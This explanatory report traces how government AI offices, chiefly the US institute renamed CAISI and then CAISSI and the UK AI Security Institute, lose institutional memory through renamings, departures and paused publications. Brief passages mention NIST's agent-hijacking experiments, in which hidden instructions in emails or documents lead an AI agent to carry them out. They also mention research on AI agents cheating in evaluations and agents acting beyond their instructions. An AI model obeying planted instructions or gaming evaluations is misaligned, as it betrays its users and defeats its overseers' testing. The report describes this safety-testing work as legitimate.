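# Loss of institutional memory when government AI offices are renamed, reorganized or defunded

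## What is institutional memory, and how does a government office lose it?

Institutional memory is an organization's ability to find and use what it learned earlier, whether that knowledge is in people, records, routines or tools. An organization has institutional amnesia when it can no longer draw on its past or does not want to. Scholars of public administration have studied both for decades, mostly in ministries, regulators and disaster agencies. Most government AI offices are only a few years old, but many have already changed names or leaders, lost staff or lost their entire budget.

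Allott (2025) describes an older and smaller case in the magazine Civil Service World. In the spring of 2011, Kathy Melling's team at the UK Department of Health was closing under the new coalition government's austerity measures. The team was made up of policy experts, some on loan and some on fixed-term contracts. Their work remained a priority, and a smaller group of civil servants was to continue it. Melling had archived all the team's material, but nobody had arranged a formal handover, so she emailed colleagues across the civil service and gave them her personal address. Within weeks officials were writing to her for help. The new team knew almost nothing about the policy, did not know where to find the files, and seemed to be redoing the work from scratch. Melling visited them several times in her free time.

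The department still had the archive, but the new team couldn't find it or use it, which is why the definition above is based on ability rather than storage. The file might show which option Melling's group preferred, but Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, told Allott that the reasons come from "people's personal recollections". Much of this is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, adds that people may be unaware of what they know, which makes it hard to pass on even when both sides are willing.

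How much the new team already knew mattered too. Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand and use knowledge that others hand over. Officials who start with almost no grasp of a policy have little of it, however good the files are.

### Where memory sits, and which shocks reach it

Christopher Pollitt located organizational memory in four places: the experience of current staff, the filing systems, the routines and standard procedures, and the norms of the organization's culture. His list appears in *Is institutional memory in decline?* (Cosstick, 2021), a report on a talk by the political scientist Dennis Grube. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) adds the memory of outside organizations that worked on the same problem.

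For an AI office, a slightly different sorting is more useful: people, records, routines, tools and outside contacts. The people remember which test results turned out to be misleading. The records are reports, emails and contracts. The routines include the checks a finding goes through before a minister sees it. The tools include the software that runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The outside contacts are the engineers, academics and foreign officials who will take the office's calls. Culture falls under both people and routines.

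The events that befall such an office do not all reach the same places.

| Shock | What it reaches directly | What it leaves alone, unless another shock comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Links and search terms for records; recognition among outside contacts | People, routines, tools |
| New reporting line | Routines for approving and sharing work; some outside contacts | Most people, records and tools |
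| Staff cut | People, their tacit knowledge and their personal contacts | Records and tools, though fewer people can use them |
| Lost budget | Tools, computing power, hiring, upkeep of records | The memory of those who stay |
| Closure | All five places at once | Whatever someone deliberately carries to a successor |

Real reorganizations usually combine several of these changes, so the table is meant to help identify what happened, not to predict what will. A new name by itself should do the least harm, because the same people still work with the same files. The damage is limited to broken links and confusion among outsiders about whom they are dealing with.

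The effect of a new reporting line is harder to judge. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information, the Trump administration was planning in October to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department's AI testing body, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Such a move can put more distance between the people who learn something and the people who need it, even though it deletes no files and dismisses no experts. Broekema expects the risk of forgetting to be low when one unit learns a lesson, stores it and applies it, and high when three separate units do these things, especially if they rarely talk. This argument is theoretical, and Broekema asks for empirical tests of it.

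How much an office forgets when staff leave depends heavily on how quickly they go. Futurum Careers' *How and why do governments forget?* (2023), an interview with three researchers in the field, explains that when people leave one at a time, newcomers hear the old stories from those who remain, but when a whole team leaves at once, nobody is left to tell them. Transfers can do similar damage even if nobody resigns. Broekema points out that teams hold large and complicated lessons jointly, so splitting up a team can destroy a lesson that no member held alone.

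Losing a budget erodes institutional memory more slowly than a sudden loss of staff. Broekema borrows two terms from medicine to describe the difference. An organization with retrograde amnesia can no longer recall old lessons but still learns new ones, while one with anterograde amnesia remembers its past but cannot retain anything new. A sudden staff cut tends to produce the retrograde form. A lost budget looks more like the anterograde form, because the evaluators who stay remember last year's tests but cannot afford to run this year's. That may be nearly as bad in a field where the models change every few months.

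### Pollitt's account of institutional amnesia

Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, defined the problem as public institutions' declining ability and willingness to use possibly relevant past experience. He described four ways this can happen. An organization may fail to record what it did, lose the records, or keep them where nobody can get at them quickly, as the new team found in Melling's case. The records may also be within reach, but nobody thinks to look, often because the prevailing mood is against looking back.

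Pollitt attributed these failures to four causes. Constant restructuring creates organizations that soon lose touch with their predecessors' files and staff, and their new managers feel pressure to show that they are doing something new. (One hospital chief executive proudly told him that she had removed all but one of the existing directors within 18 months.) Records move from paper to computers and then between kinds of software, and some go missing at each step, along with the knowledge of who wrote a document and why. Fewer people spend a whole career in public service. The last cause is management fashion. The other three destroy memory as a by-product, but this one involves a value judgment, because some popular techniques treat the past as irrelevant or interest in it as defeatist.

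A senior European Commission official told Pollitt that the archives held plenty of past analyses, but staff had no time to consult them, and after enough job moves some did not know the analyses existed. Turnover at the UK telecoms regulator OFTEL was so high that its outside consultants were sometimes its best available memory. A manager at a UK government agency complained of having to explain again every year why the agency had its money, because the parent department "keep changing the staff". Pollitt also counted the index entries in ten public management textbooks and found 58 related to change, 46 to learning and one to memory.

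None of this measures how common amnesia is, and Pollitt acknowledged that the research needed to establish its extent had not been done. Cosstick reports a sharper objection from Grube, who doubts that there was ever a time when officials stayed in their posts and government remembered, because the Fulton Report on the British civil service had already identified high turnover as a problem in 1968. This objection challenges the claim that institutional memory is declining, but not the mechanisms Pollitt described, one of which fits AI offices well. He thought precedent had the least influence in task forces and project teams, the temporary units that governments set up to do new things quickly, and he suspected that these units also kept poor records.

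### Stark's four causes

Nearly two decades later, Stark (2019), in *Explaining institutional amnesia in government*, asked why some agencies forget more than others. According to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), Stark studied four public inquiries: the Pitt Review of the 2007 floods in England, the royal commissions on the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and on the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, and the commission on the SARS outbreak in Ontario. He interviewed 100 ministers, policy officials and public sector leaders who had been involved. Inquiries publish their lessons, so missing paperwork can hardly be the main reason why governments later forgot them.

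The interviewees most often blamed memory loss on churn, meaning repeated staff turnover and restructuring. Churn was worst in central agencies, those closest to executive decisions, because they attract ambitious officials who move on quickly. Departments with a single policy field lost memory somewhat more slowly, partly because outside interest groups kept repeating the same message to them. Expert agencies retained memory best. Their specialists stayed to develop their expertise, and the agencies treated preserving memory as part of the job. Turnover data from Australia, New Zealand and the UK support the finding about central agencies, as the researchers in the Futurum Careers interview found the highest turnover around the prime minister.

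Stark's next cause is absorptive capacity, which here has a different sense from the one above. He means an organization's ability to build a reform into its existing systems before the reform gets lost. This was difficult in planning law, where new rules on floods, bushfires and earthquake-prone buildings had to fit into complicated existing systems, and some of the lessons were never properly adopted. Independent oversight helped. Victoria appointed a monitor to follow up the bushfire commission's recommendations, and the monitor's checks made sure that agencies kept their commitments.

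Some forgetting is strategic. Interviewees said electoral cycles and media pressure make elected politicians almost incapable of holding memory, but they also described people encouraging forgetting because it suited them. Stark's 2024 article explains that a clear, shared memory of events is hard to manipulate, so anyone who wants to reframe the past benefits when that memory fades.

The remaining cause is the absence of historical storytelling. Agencies remembered better when they had people who could tell newcomers what had happened in a crisis and why the rules now looked as they did. Without such people, an office keeps following a procedure after the reason for it has been forgotten. It does not know what would go wrong if it stopped, so it has no good answer for a new minister who proposes to scrap the procedure.

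These explanations rest on what participants said, and long-serving officials may well blame churn because they see it every day. The study also covers only countries with British-style permanent civil services. In the United States, a new president replaces the top layer of officials, so more of the churn there happens at once.

### Memory as a story that many people tell

In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues propose that institutional memory consists of "dynamic" memories that people in many organizations retell and revise. A story becomes institutional memory when people build it into the way they work. Corbett, Grube and colleagues think it is a mistake to start by looking for where memory is stored. They call the usual view "static" because it treats memory as a single objective record that stays in a department's files until someone retrieves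 it.

Corbett, Grube and colleagues interviewed 40 people about four policies: an abandoned British plan for zero-carbon homes, compulsory smart electricity meters in Victoria, a joint effort by five New Zealand justice agencies, and a Tasmanian plan against family violence. One Tasmanian official recalled that an earlier bushfire task force had left a checklist that would have been useful, but nobody had looked at it. An official in Victoria said the documents on the meter program were all available, but wondered who a newcomer could now talk to frankly about what had gone wrong. In a London School of Economics blog post summarizing their argument, the researchers say that people can retrieve memories from documents only by interpreting them. They think governments need to keep files, but that files are not enough.

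Their own material gives the older view some support, though. The New Zealand agencies wrote everything down and ran a strong central secretariat, and one manager there credited processes that outlast individuals, provided "everybody doesn't change at once". Dispersed memory also has weaknesses. A representative of the British building industry admitted that nobody saw the need to record the lessons because they were still fresh in people's heads. Outside holders of memory also have their own interests. One consumer advocate said that in Victoria, industry had all the expertise and neither the government nor the regulator had any.

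The two accounts imply different losses when a government breaks up an office. If memory is something an office stores, the office loses whatever leaves the building, and a complete archive plus a core of retained staff should save most of it. If memory is something people retell, even a complete archive is worth little when nobody can interpret it, but a team that scatters and keeps working on the same subject may preserve a great deal. The case of the Zero Carbon Hub, a joint public-private body behind the British housing policy, roughly fits the storytelling account. The government dropped the policy in 2015 and the Hub closed, with some money set aside for an online repository of its publications. Its managing director then founded a company with the same technical and project directors and carried on much of the work. The memory survived outside government, so officials would have to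 know whom to ask for it.

Stark and all four of the storytelling authors, once in rival camps, have since written a book together. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026) holds that British, Australian and New Zealand bureaucracies do suffer from amnesia, and that they lose memory through relationships, culture and shared meaning. On that view, anyone tracing what a closed office knew should ask where the files went and whether the people who understand them can still be consulted.

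### What government AI offices do, and why they depend on a few people

Some government AI offices, such as the US institute inside the Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute, test systems that private companies build. Others write guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, writes it for companies and other agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president. Teams in ordinary departments buy AI systems, negotiate the contracts and check whether the products work.

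An AI office's tasks depend on different parts of its institutional memory. Testing requires tools and a good deal of tacit skill, such as the ability to tell whether a model failed because it can't do the task or because someone set up the test badly. Writing guidance requires a record of why the drafters rejected other wordings. Advising depends on judgment and contacts, and procurement requires knowing what the vendor promised last time.

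An old department can rely on long-serving officials, established procedures and retired staff who still live nearby. In a three-year-old office, only the people who set it up know why it works as it does. Its methods are still changing, so written versions lag behind the practice, and its relations with AI companies may depend on a few personal acquaintances. Stark's categories suggest opposite conclusions about how well an AI institute will retain its memory. It is an expert agency, the type that retains memory best because its specialists stay, but political attention pushes it toward the top of government, where people stay the shortest time.

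*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the head of what was then the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had resigned after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the "tiny" office still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing matters because published research is the only part of an office's memory that outsiders can keep a copy of.

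## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute after January 2025?

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's first budget at $10 million. The institute had no power to compel companies, so it worked by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which let its staff test their models before and after release. Over the next few months, according to NIST's list of releases, the institute ran two joint pre-deployment tests with its UK counterpart, helped host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and published a second draft of its guidelines for developers.

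When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the institute was 14 months old and its agreements with companies were less than seven months old. Kelly left in February and later joined Anthropic. The same month, the press reported that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, who had recently been hired or moved to a new post and had fewer protections against dismissal. The institute looked especially exposed because it had done most of its hiring within the past year. In early March, NIST dismissed about 70 people across the agency. It is unclear how many of them, if any, worked at the institute.

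At least one line of research survived these changes intact. In January 2025 the institute's researchers published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it carries them out. For the experiments, they built a mock office workspace and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. By March 2026, according to a slide deck NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee, the staff had added an automated system that evolves new attacks against each model it tests. Four months later they were running a private benchmark of the same design on a new Chinese model. Someone who understood the January 2025 work evidently stayed, or explained it well before leaving.

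### A new name and a narrower mission

On June 3, 2025, MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. Lutnick called CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in a press release still listed on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, and promised in the same statement that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

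Under both its old and new missions, the institute signs voluntary agreements with AI companies, tests their models and writes guidelines. The missions differ most in the risks they cover. In 2024 the institute defined its field to include public safety and individual rights as well as national security. The current text, on the NIST web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the center focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It no longer mentions individual rights or uses the word "safety".

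Under its new mission, the center must also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told NIST to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

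Narrowing an institute's mission can destroy knowledge that would survive a change of name. Staff who worked on a dropped subject have no reason to update their methods, which soon become outdated in a field that moves this quickly. This resembles what Stark calls strategic forgetting, except that here the government announced it. The institute may not have learned much about individual rights by June 2025, however, because it had existed for 19 months and its published tests had concentrated on what models could do. The loss may have been mostly of work it would otherwise have started.

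Some outsiders welcomed the change as the best available outcome. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and credited bipartisan support for it.

CAISI's work over the following nine months mostly supports this. The center evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. In November it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The staff also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, drafted guidelines on automated testing, and received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents.

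By March 2026, according to NIST's slides, CAISI had memoranda of understanding with three leading AI companies, the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. The company agreements gave CAISI early access to models, waived terms of service so that its testers could try to break the safeguards, and let both sides share results confidentially. CAISI also had agreements with outside evaluators such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. It chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in experts from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

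NIST had little reason to dwell on its losses in slides for its own advisers, and the slides contain no staff numbers. NIST does end them by asking the advisers how it could speed up "recruitment of talented AI researchers", which suggests that hiring was a problem. Still, renaming the institute seems to have done it little damage, since an office that had lost the knowledge it needed to do its job could hardly have kept up this volume of technical work.

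### Two departures at the top in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was out within days, and published accounts disagree about how it happened.

Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal that Burns was still a candidate going through the hiring formalities when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The Washington Post reported the next day that the White House had fired him. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites the Post's report and says Burns was "ousted" four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI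 agency we need* gives the same account and attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk.

The two accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had started work. The Daily Signal's article carries a note that an earlier version described him as leaving CAISI, so its reporters also seem to have been unsure at first. Neither account implies much loss of institutional memory, because four days is too short to learn what an office knows. The removal more likely hurt recruitment. The people best qualified to test advanced models tend to come from the companies that build them, and after Burns's removal they had reason to think they could lose the job because of a former employer.

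His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been director of NIST, the center's parent agency, only since June 30.

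The leadership changes did not alter the center's formal mission, and there is no sign that testing stopped. But a director knows which officials to call, what a company's executives promised in private, and how far a finding can go before someone objects. CAISI depended on its director's contacts more than most agencies do because Congress had never written its duties into law. A director who leaves after three months takes any contacts he has made with him, and an acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time to replace them.

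Transformer describes an episode from Fall's time in which this seems to have mattered. The government used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, then later lifted the block. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The decision came out of a contest among senior figures, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. The government had the relevant knowledge but made little use of it, which Pollitt would also count as amnesia.

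### The June 2026 order on testing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sets out its main provisions. The Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. The three officials also set how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Companies can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

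This moved the lead on cyber testing to other agencies but did not move the people who had been doing it. In March, CAISI had described itself as the "central hub" for model testing across the government, and the NSA and CISA took part in the taskforce it chaired. Three months later, those two agencies and the Treasury, which was not a listed member of the taskforce, were in charge of the most sensitive benchmarks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

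The change is reasonable to defend, because the NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and some test results could help an attacker. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wrote to complain about a related decision, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. The mission text still gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, so the two roles are compatible in principle. In practice, the NSA's testers will need to ask CAISI's what they have already tried. Otherwise the government will relearn the same lessons and record them in files that many of CAISI's partners cannot read.

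### When did the institute stop publishing?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

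The pause did not take hold all at once, as the dates of the center's publications show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the order to pause publication |
| July 17 | CAISI releases an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16 |
| July 23 | CAISI and the UK institute release a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
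| August 12 | The two institutes update the Kimi K3 assessment |
| October | The center, under its new name, publishes guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA |

The July assessments rule out a complete halt in June. CAISI (2026) finished work on GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released the results on July 17. The full report gives the developer's market value as of the release date, so someone was still editing it that day. Both July assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The order may have covered only American models, or the White House may have approved exceptions for Chinese ones, which CAISI was supposed to evaluate under the administration's own AI Action Plan. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

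The center seems to have published no model assessments after the one of Kimi K3. NIST's list of AI news includes no later one, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the GLM-5.2 report. In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. That seems true of model assessments but not of the center's output as a whole. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things that nobody told them to do. Later, the center asked for public comments, until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift".

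Guidance records the method an office has settled on, while an assessment records what happened when staff applied a method to a particular model. Outsiders can use an assessment to check later results or to notice that something has changed. A government can therefore publish plenty of guidance without adding anything to the public record of what its testers have found since July.

The July reports are good evidence of what the center still knew. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the new model on the same scale as earlier American and Chinese models, a comparison that required the center's old data. The staff use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.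 The calculation includes results from benchmarks that the center no longer treats as its main tests, and the report refers readers to the center's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation for descriptions of them.

The center also seems to have kept its access to companies until then. To compare the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with American ones, the staff tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent on a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The report on a Chinese model therefore gave outsiders some information about American ones, and they have lost that source too if the assessments have ended.

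UK AISI and CAISI's joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows that their working relationship had also survived. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps and completed all 32 once, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

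Even careful reports can omit details that only the staff know. The Kimi K3 report from July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on a software-flaw benchmark, while CAISI's own report six days earlier gave it 21.4 percent on the same benchmark. The Kimi K3 report does not explain the difference. The British testers may have set the model up differently, or the two reports may have counted partial successes in different ways. The people who ran the tests would know, but a successor with only the two documents could spend days working it out.

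### What Congress asked

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, on June 26, before the August date the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help researchers outside government. He particularly valued CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models because companies could use them to avoid unsafe products.

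Khanna then wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked why Burns and Fall had been removed, why documentation of the company agreements had been deleted and why assessment reports had been blocked. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He requested answers by September 1.

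CAISI has reportedly left censorship out of its latest evaluations, and its publications are consistent with that. In March, NIST's slides still listed work under the heading "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". The GLM-5.2 report covers general capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, with no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 report deals only with cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the staff stopped running the censorship tests or ran them and kept the results private. If they still run them, the center has kept the skill and outsiders just can't see the results, but if they stopped, it is losing the ability to do a job that the president's plan assigned to it.

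### The second renaming and the move toward the White House

In the autumn the institute got its third name in 16 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change happened between mid-August and October 12, most likely in the last two weeks of that period. Khanna was still writing to Lutnick about CAISI on August 13. In September Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and Morales (2026) had reported the instruction by September 30 in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Reuters used the center's new name on October 12, and the center's incident guidance used it later that month.

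The change was almost entirely in name. The first duty on CAISI's June 2025 list, as SSTI reproduced it at the time, was to work with NIST to improve the security of "AI systems" and to help industry develop voluntary standards together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The version now on NIST's website uses "SI systems" and replaces the laboratory with "NIST staff". The rest of the mission has the same character, and the page still displays the GLM-5.2 assessment under the CAISI name.

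The change in reporting line matters more, and it began well before it became public. Reuters, relaying The Information's report of October 12, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been April, the month Burns arrived and left. This means Cairncross was already co-managing the center when he took part in the decision to stop its reports. Under the October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

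By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement involved more people than three senior officials and was less formal than a transfer, so the two reports may describe different stages of the same plan. CAISSI remained part of the Commerce Department, and Raman was still its acting director.

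This could help or hurt the government's memory. Broekema expects the least forgetting where the people who learn a lesson also apply it, and during the Mythos episode the people deciding were far removed from the people testing. Having three officials who know the test results work near the decision-makers would reduce that distance. But the officials would also be further from the laboratory, and might soon be passing on knowledge that the testers had since revised. Stark found that memory lasts longest in expert agencies like the one they would be leaving, and fades fastest at the center of government, where they would be going.

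### How many people work there, and who stayed?

There seems to be no official public headcount for the institute under any of its names, so every figure is an estimate. Transformer estimates that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US one. Claims that the center employs several hundred people have no primary source. They may come from a misreading of NIST's slides, which give a figure of more than 290 for the outside organizations in the center's research consortium.

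Funding is better documented. The center still receives about $10 million a year from Congress, the same amount reported for 2024. Transformer's total of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. So the institute has not been defunded, but its basic budget has not grown even though it has to test many more models. In the summer, a House committee worked on a bill that would raise the amount to $20 million.

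Public reporting names very few of the technical staff. The best known is Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and joined the institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. Transformer still listed him in that job in the summer of 2026. If he has stayed since 2024, he was there for both renamings, the dismissals at NIST and every change of director, and he can explain decisions made before almost all of his superiors arrived. Andrew Kane was chief of staff in March 2026. Of those known to have left, Kelly went to Anthropic, and Burns and Fall were there too briefly to take much knowledge with them.

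The Associated Press also mentions "departures" from the center but gives no names, numbers or dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether people left one at a time or together. The difference matters because in an office this small, three or four people may be the only ones who understand a particular test. The continuity in the July reports suggests that the center had not lost a whole group like that by then. There have been no assessments since, so outsiders no longer have their main way of telling whether it has lost one later.

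### Lost independence, or a mission that survived?

Critics of the administration worry most about independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wants nonpartisan technical experts to carry out policy on such powerful institutions. Other critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. No altered report has come to light, but the protections have weakened. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy on August 19 and removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The policy covers the whole department, including NIST, which the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names among the agencies whose work the public relies on.

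Independence helps an institute preserve what it learns, as well as report it honestly. If officials delay or soften a finding before it goes into a report, the report becomes a poor record of what the testers learned. Only the people who ran the test will remember the true result, and a successor who trusts the report will be wrong in a way that is hard to detect.

Critics also argue that the center's expertise no longer matters. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI's agreements provide for sharing results confidentially, and the documents might never mention a problem that a company quietly fixed. The lack of credit does fit Transformer's broader judgment that the center was "sidelined" while it continued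 to do good technical work.

More hopeful observers can cite that work. The same testing program has continued through two renamings and several changes of leader, and the agreements with companies and the UK institute were still producing results in July 2026. The center also wrote the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, which shows that they have not replaced it. Some observers also expect that being closer to Trump would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, which lets the center test its models under a voluntary agreement, called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the publication pause became public.

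The evidence up to July better supports the hopeful view on expertise, but the critics have the stronger case on publication, where the change is plain. The effect of the White House's closer supervision depends largely on which three officials move and who takes over their work at NIST. The administration has not named the three, but Christiano is senior enough to be one of them. If he moves, the remaining testers will still have their benchmarks and data, but they will have to go to the White House to ask why the early tests were designed as they were.

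## What did the UK institute keep when its name changed?

The UK institute started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it, and Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran it. That November, when Sunak hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and both men stayed. On February 14, 2025, seven months after Labour took office, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

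The US institute got its first new name less than four months later. Both governments dropped the word "safety" and gave national security more prominence. Almost all of the UK institute's visible work continued.

### What the new mission dropped, kept and added

In 2023 Sunak's government gave the institute a broad remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the remote possibility that people lose control of AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the new name, concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward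 Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original mandate.

As in the United States, the institute's stated mission shrank more than its work did, so Kyle was right about the work and eWeek was right about the mandate. The institute, which signs its publications as UK AISI, lists dated posts on its blog. The titles from the year before the renaming cover model testing, safeguards, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), and none of them mentions bias.

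Several projects continued through the change. The institute published principles for testing safeguards ten days before the name change and a follow-up that May. It invited applications for research grants in October 2024 and named 20 winners in April 2025. Its researchers had studied in 2024 whether people want AI to seem human, and under the new name they studied how chatbots inform voters and persuade people. Those subjects are close to misinformation, which was part of the original mandate.

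Loss of control also stayed on the list. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, "open or closed". By July 2026, the institute had found that open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

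The main addition was a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. It seems to have been a real addition, because the institute has since published a plan for tackling AI-generated child abuse images and a way to measure how much AI models help people commit fraud.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different concern, that the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory was a sign the government was turning toward military and national security uses of AI. The blog is a poor test of this, because work for the Ministry of Defence is the least likely to appear there.

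### Who left, and where they went

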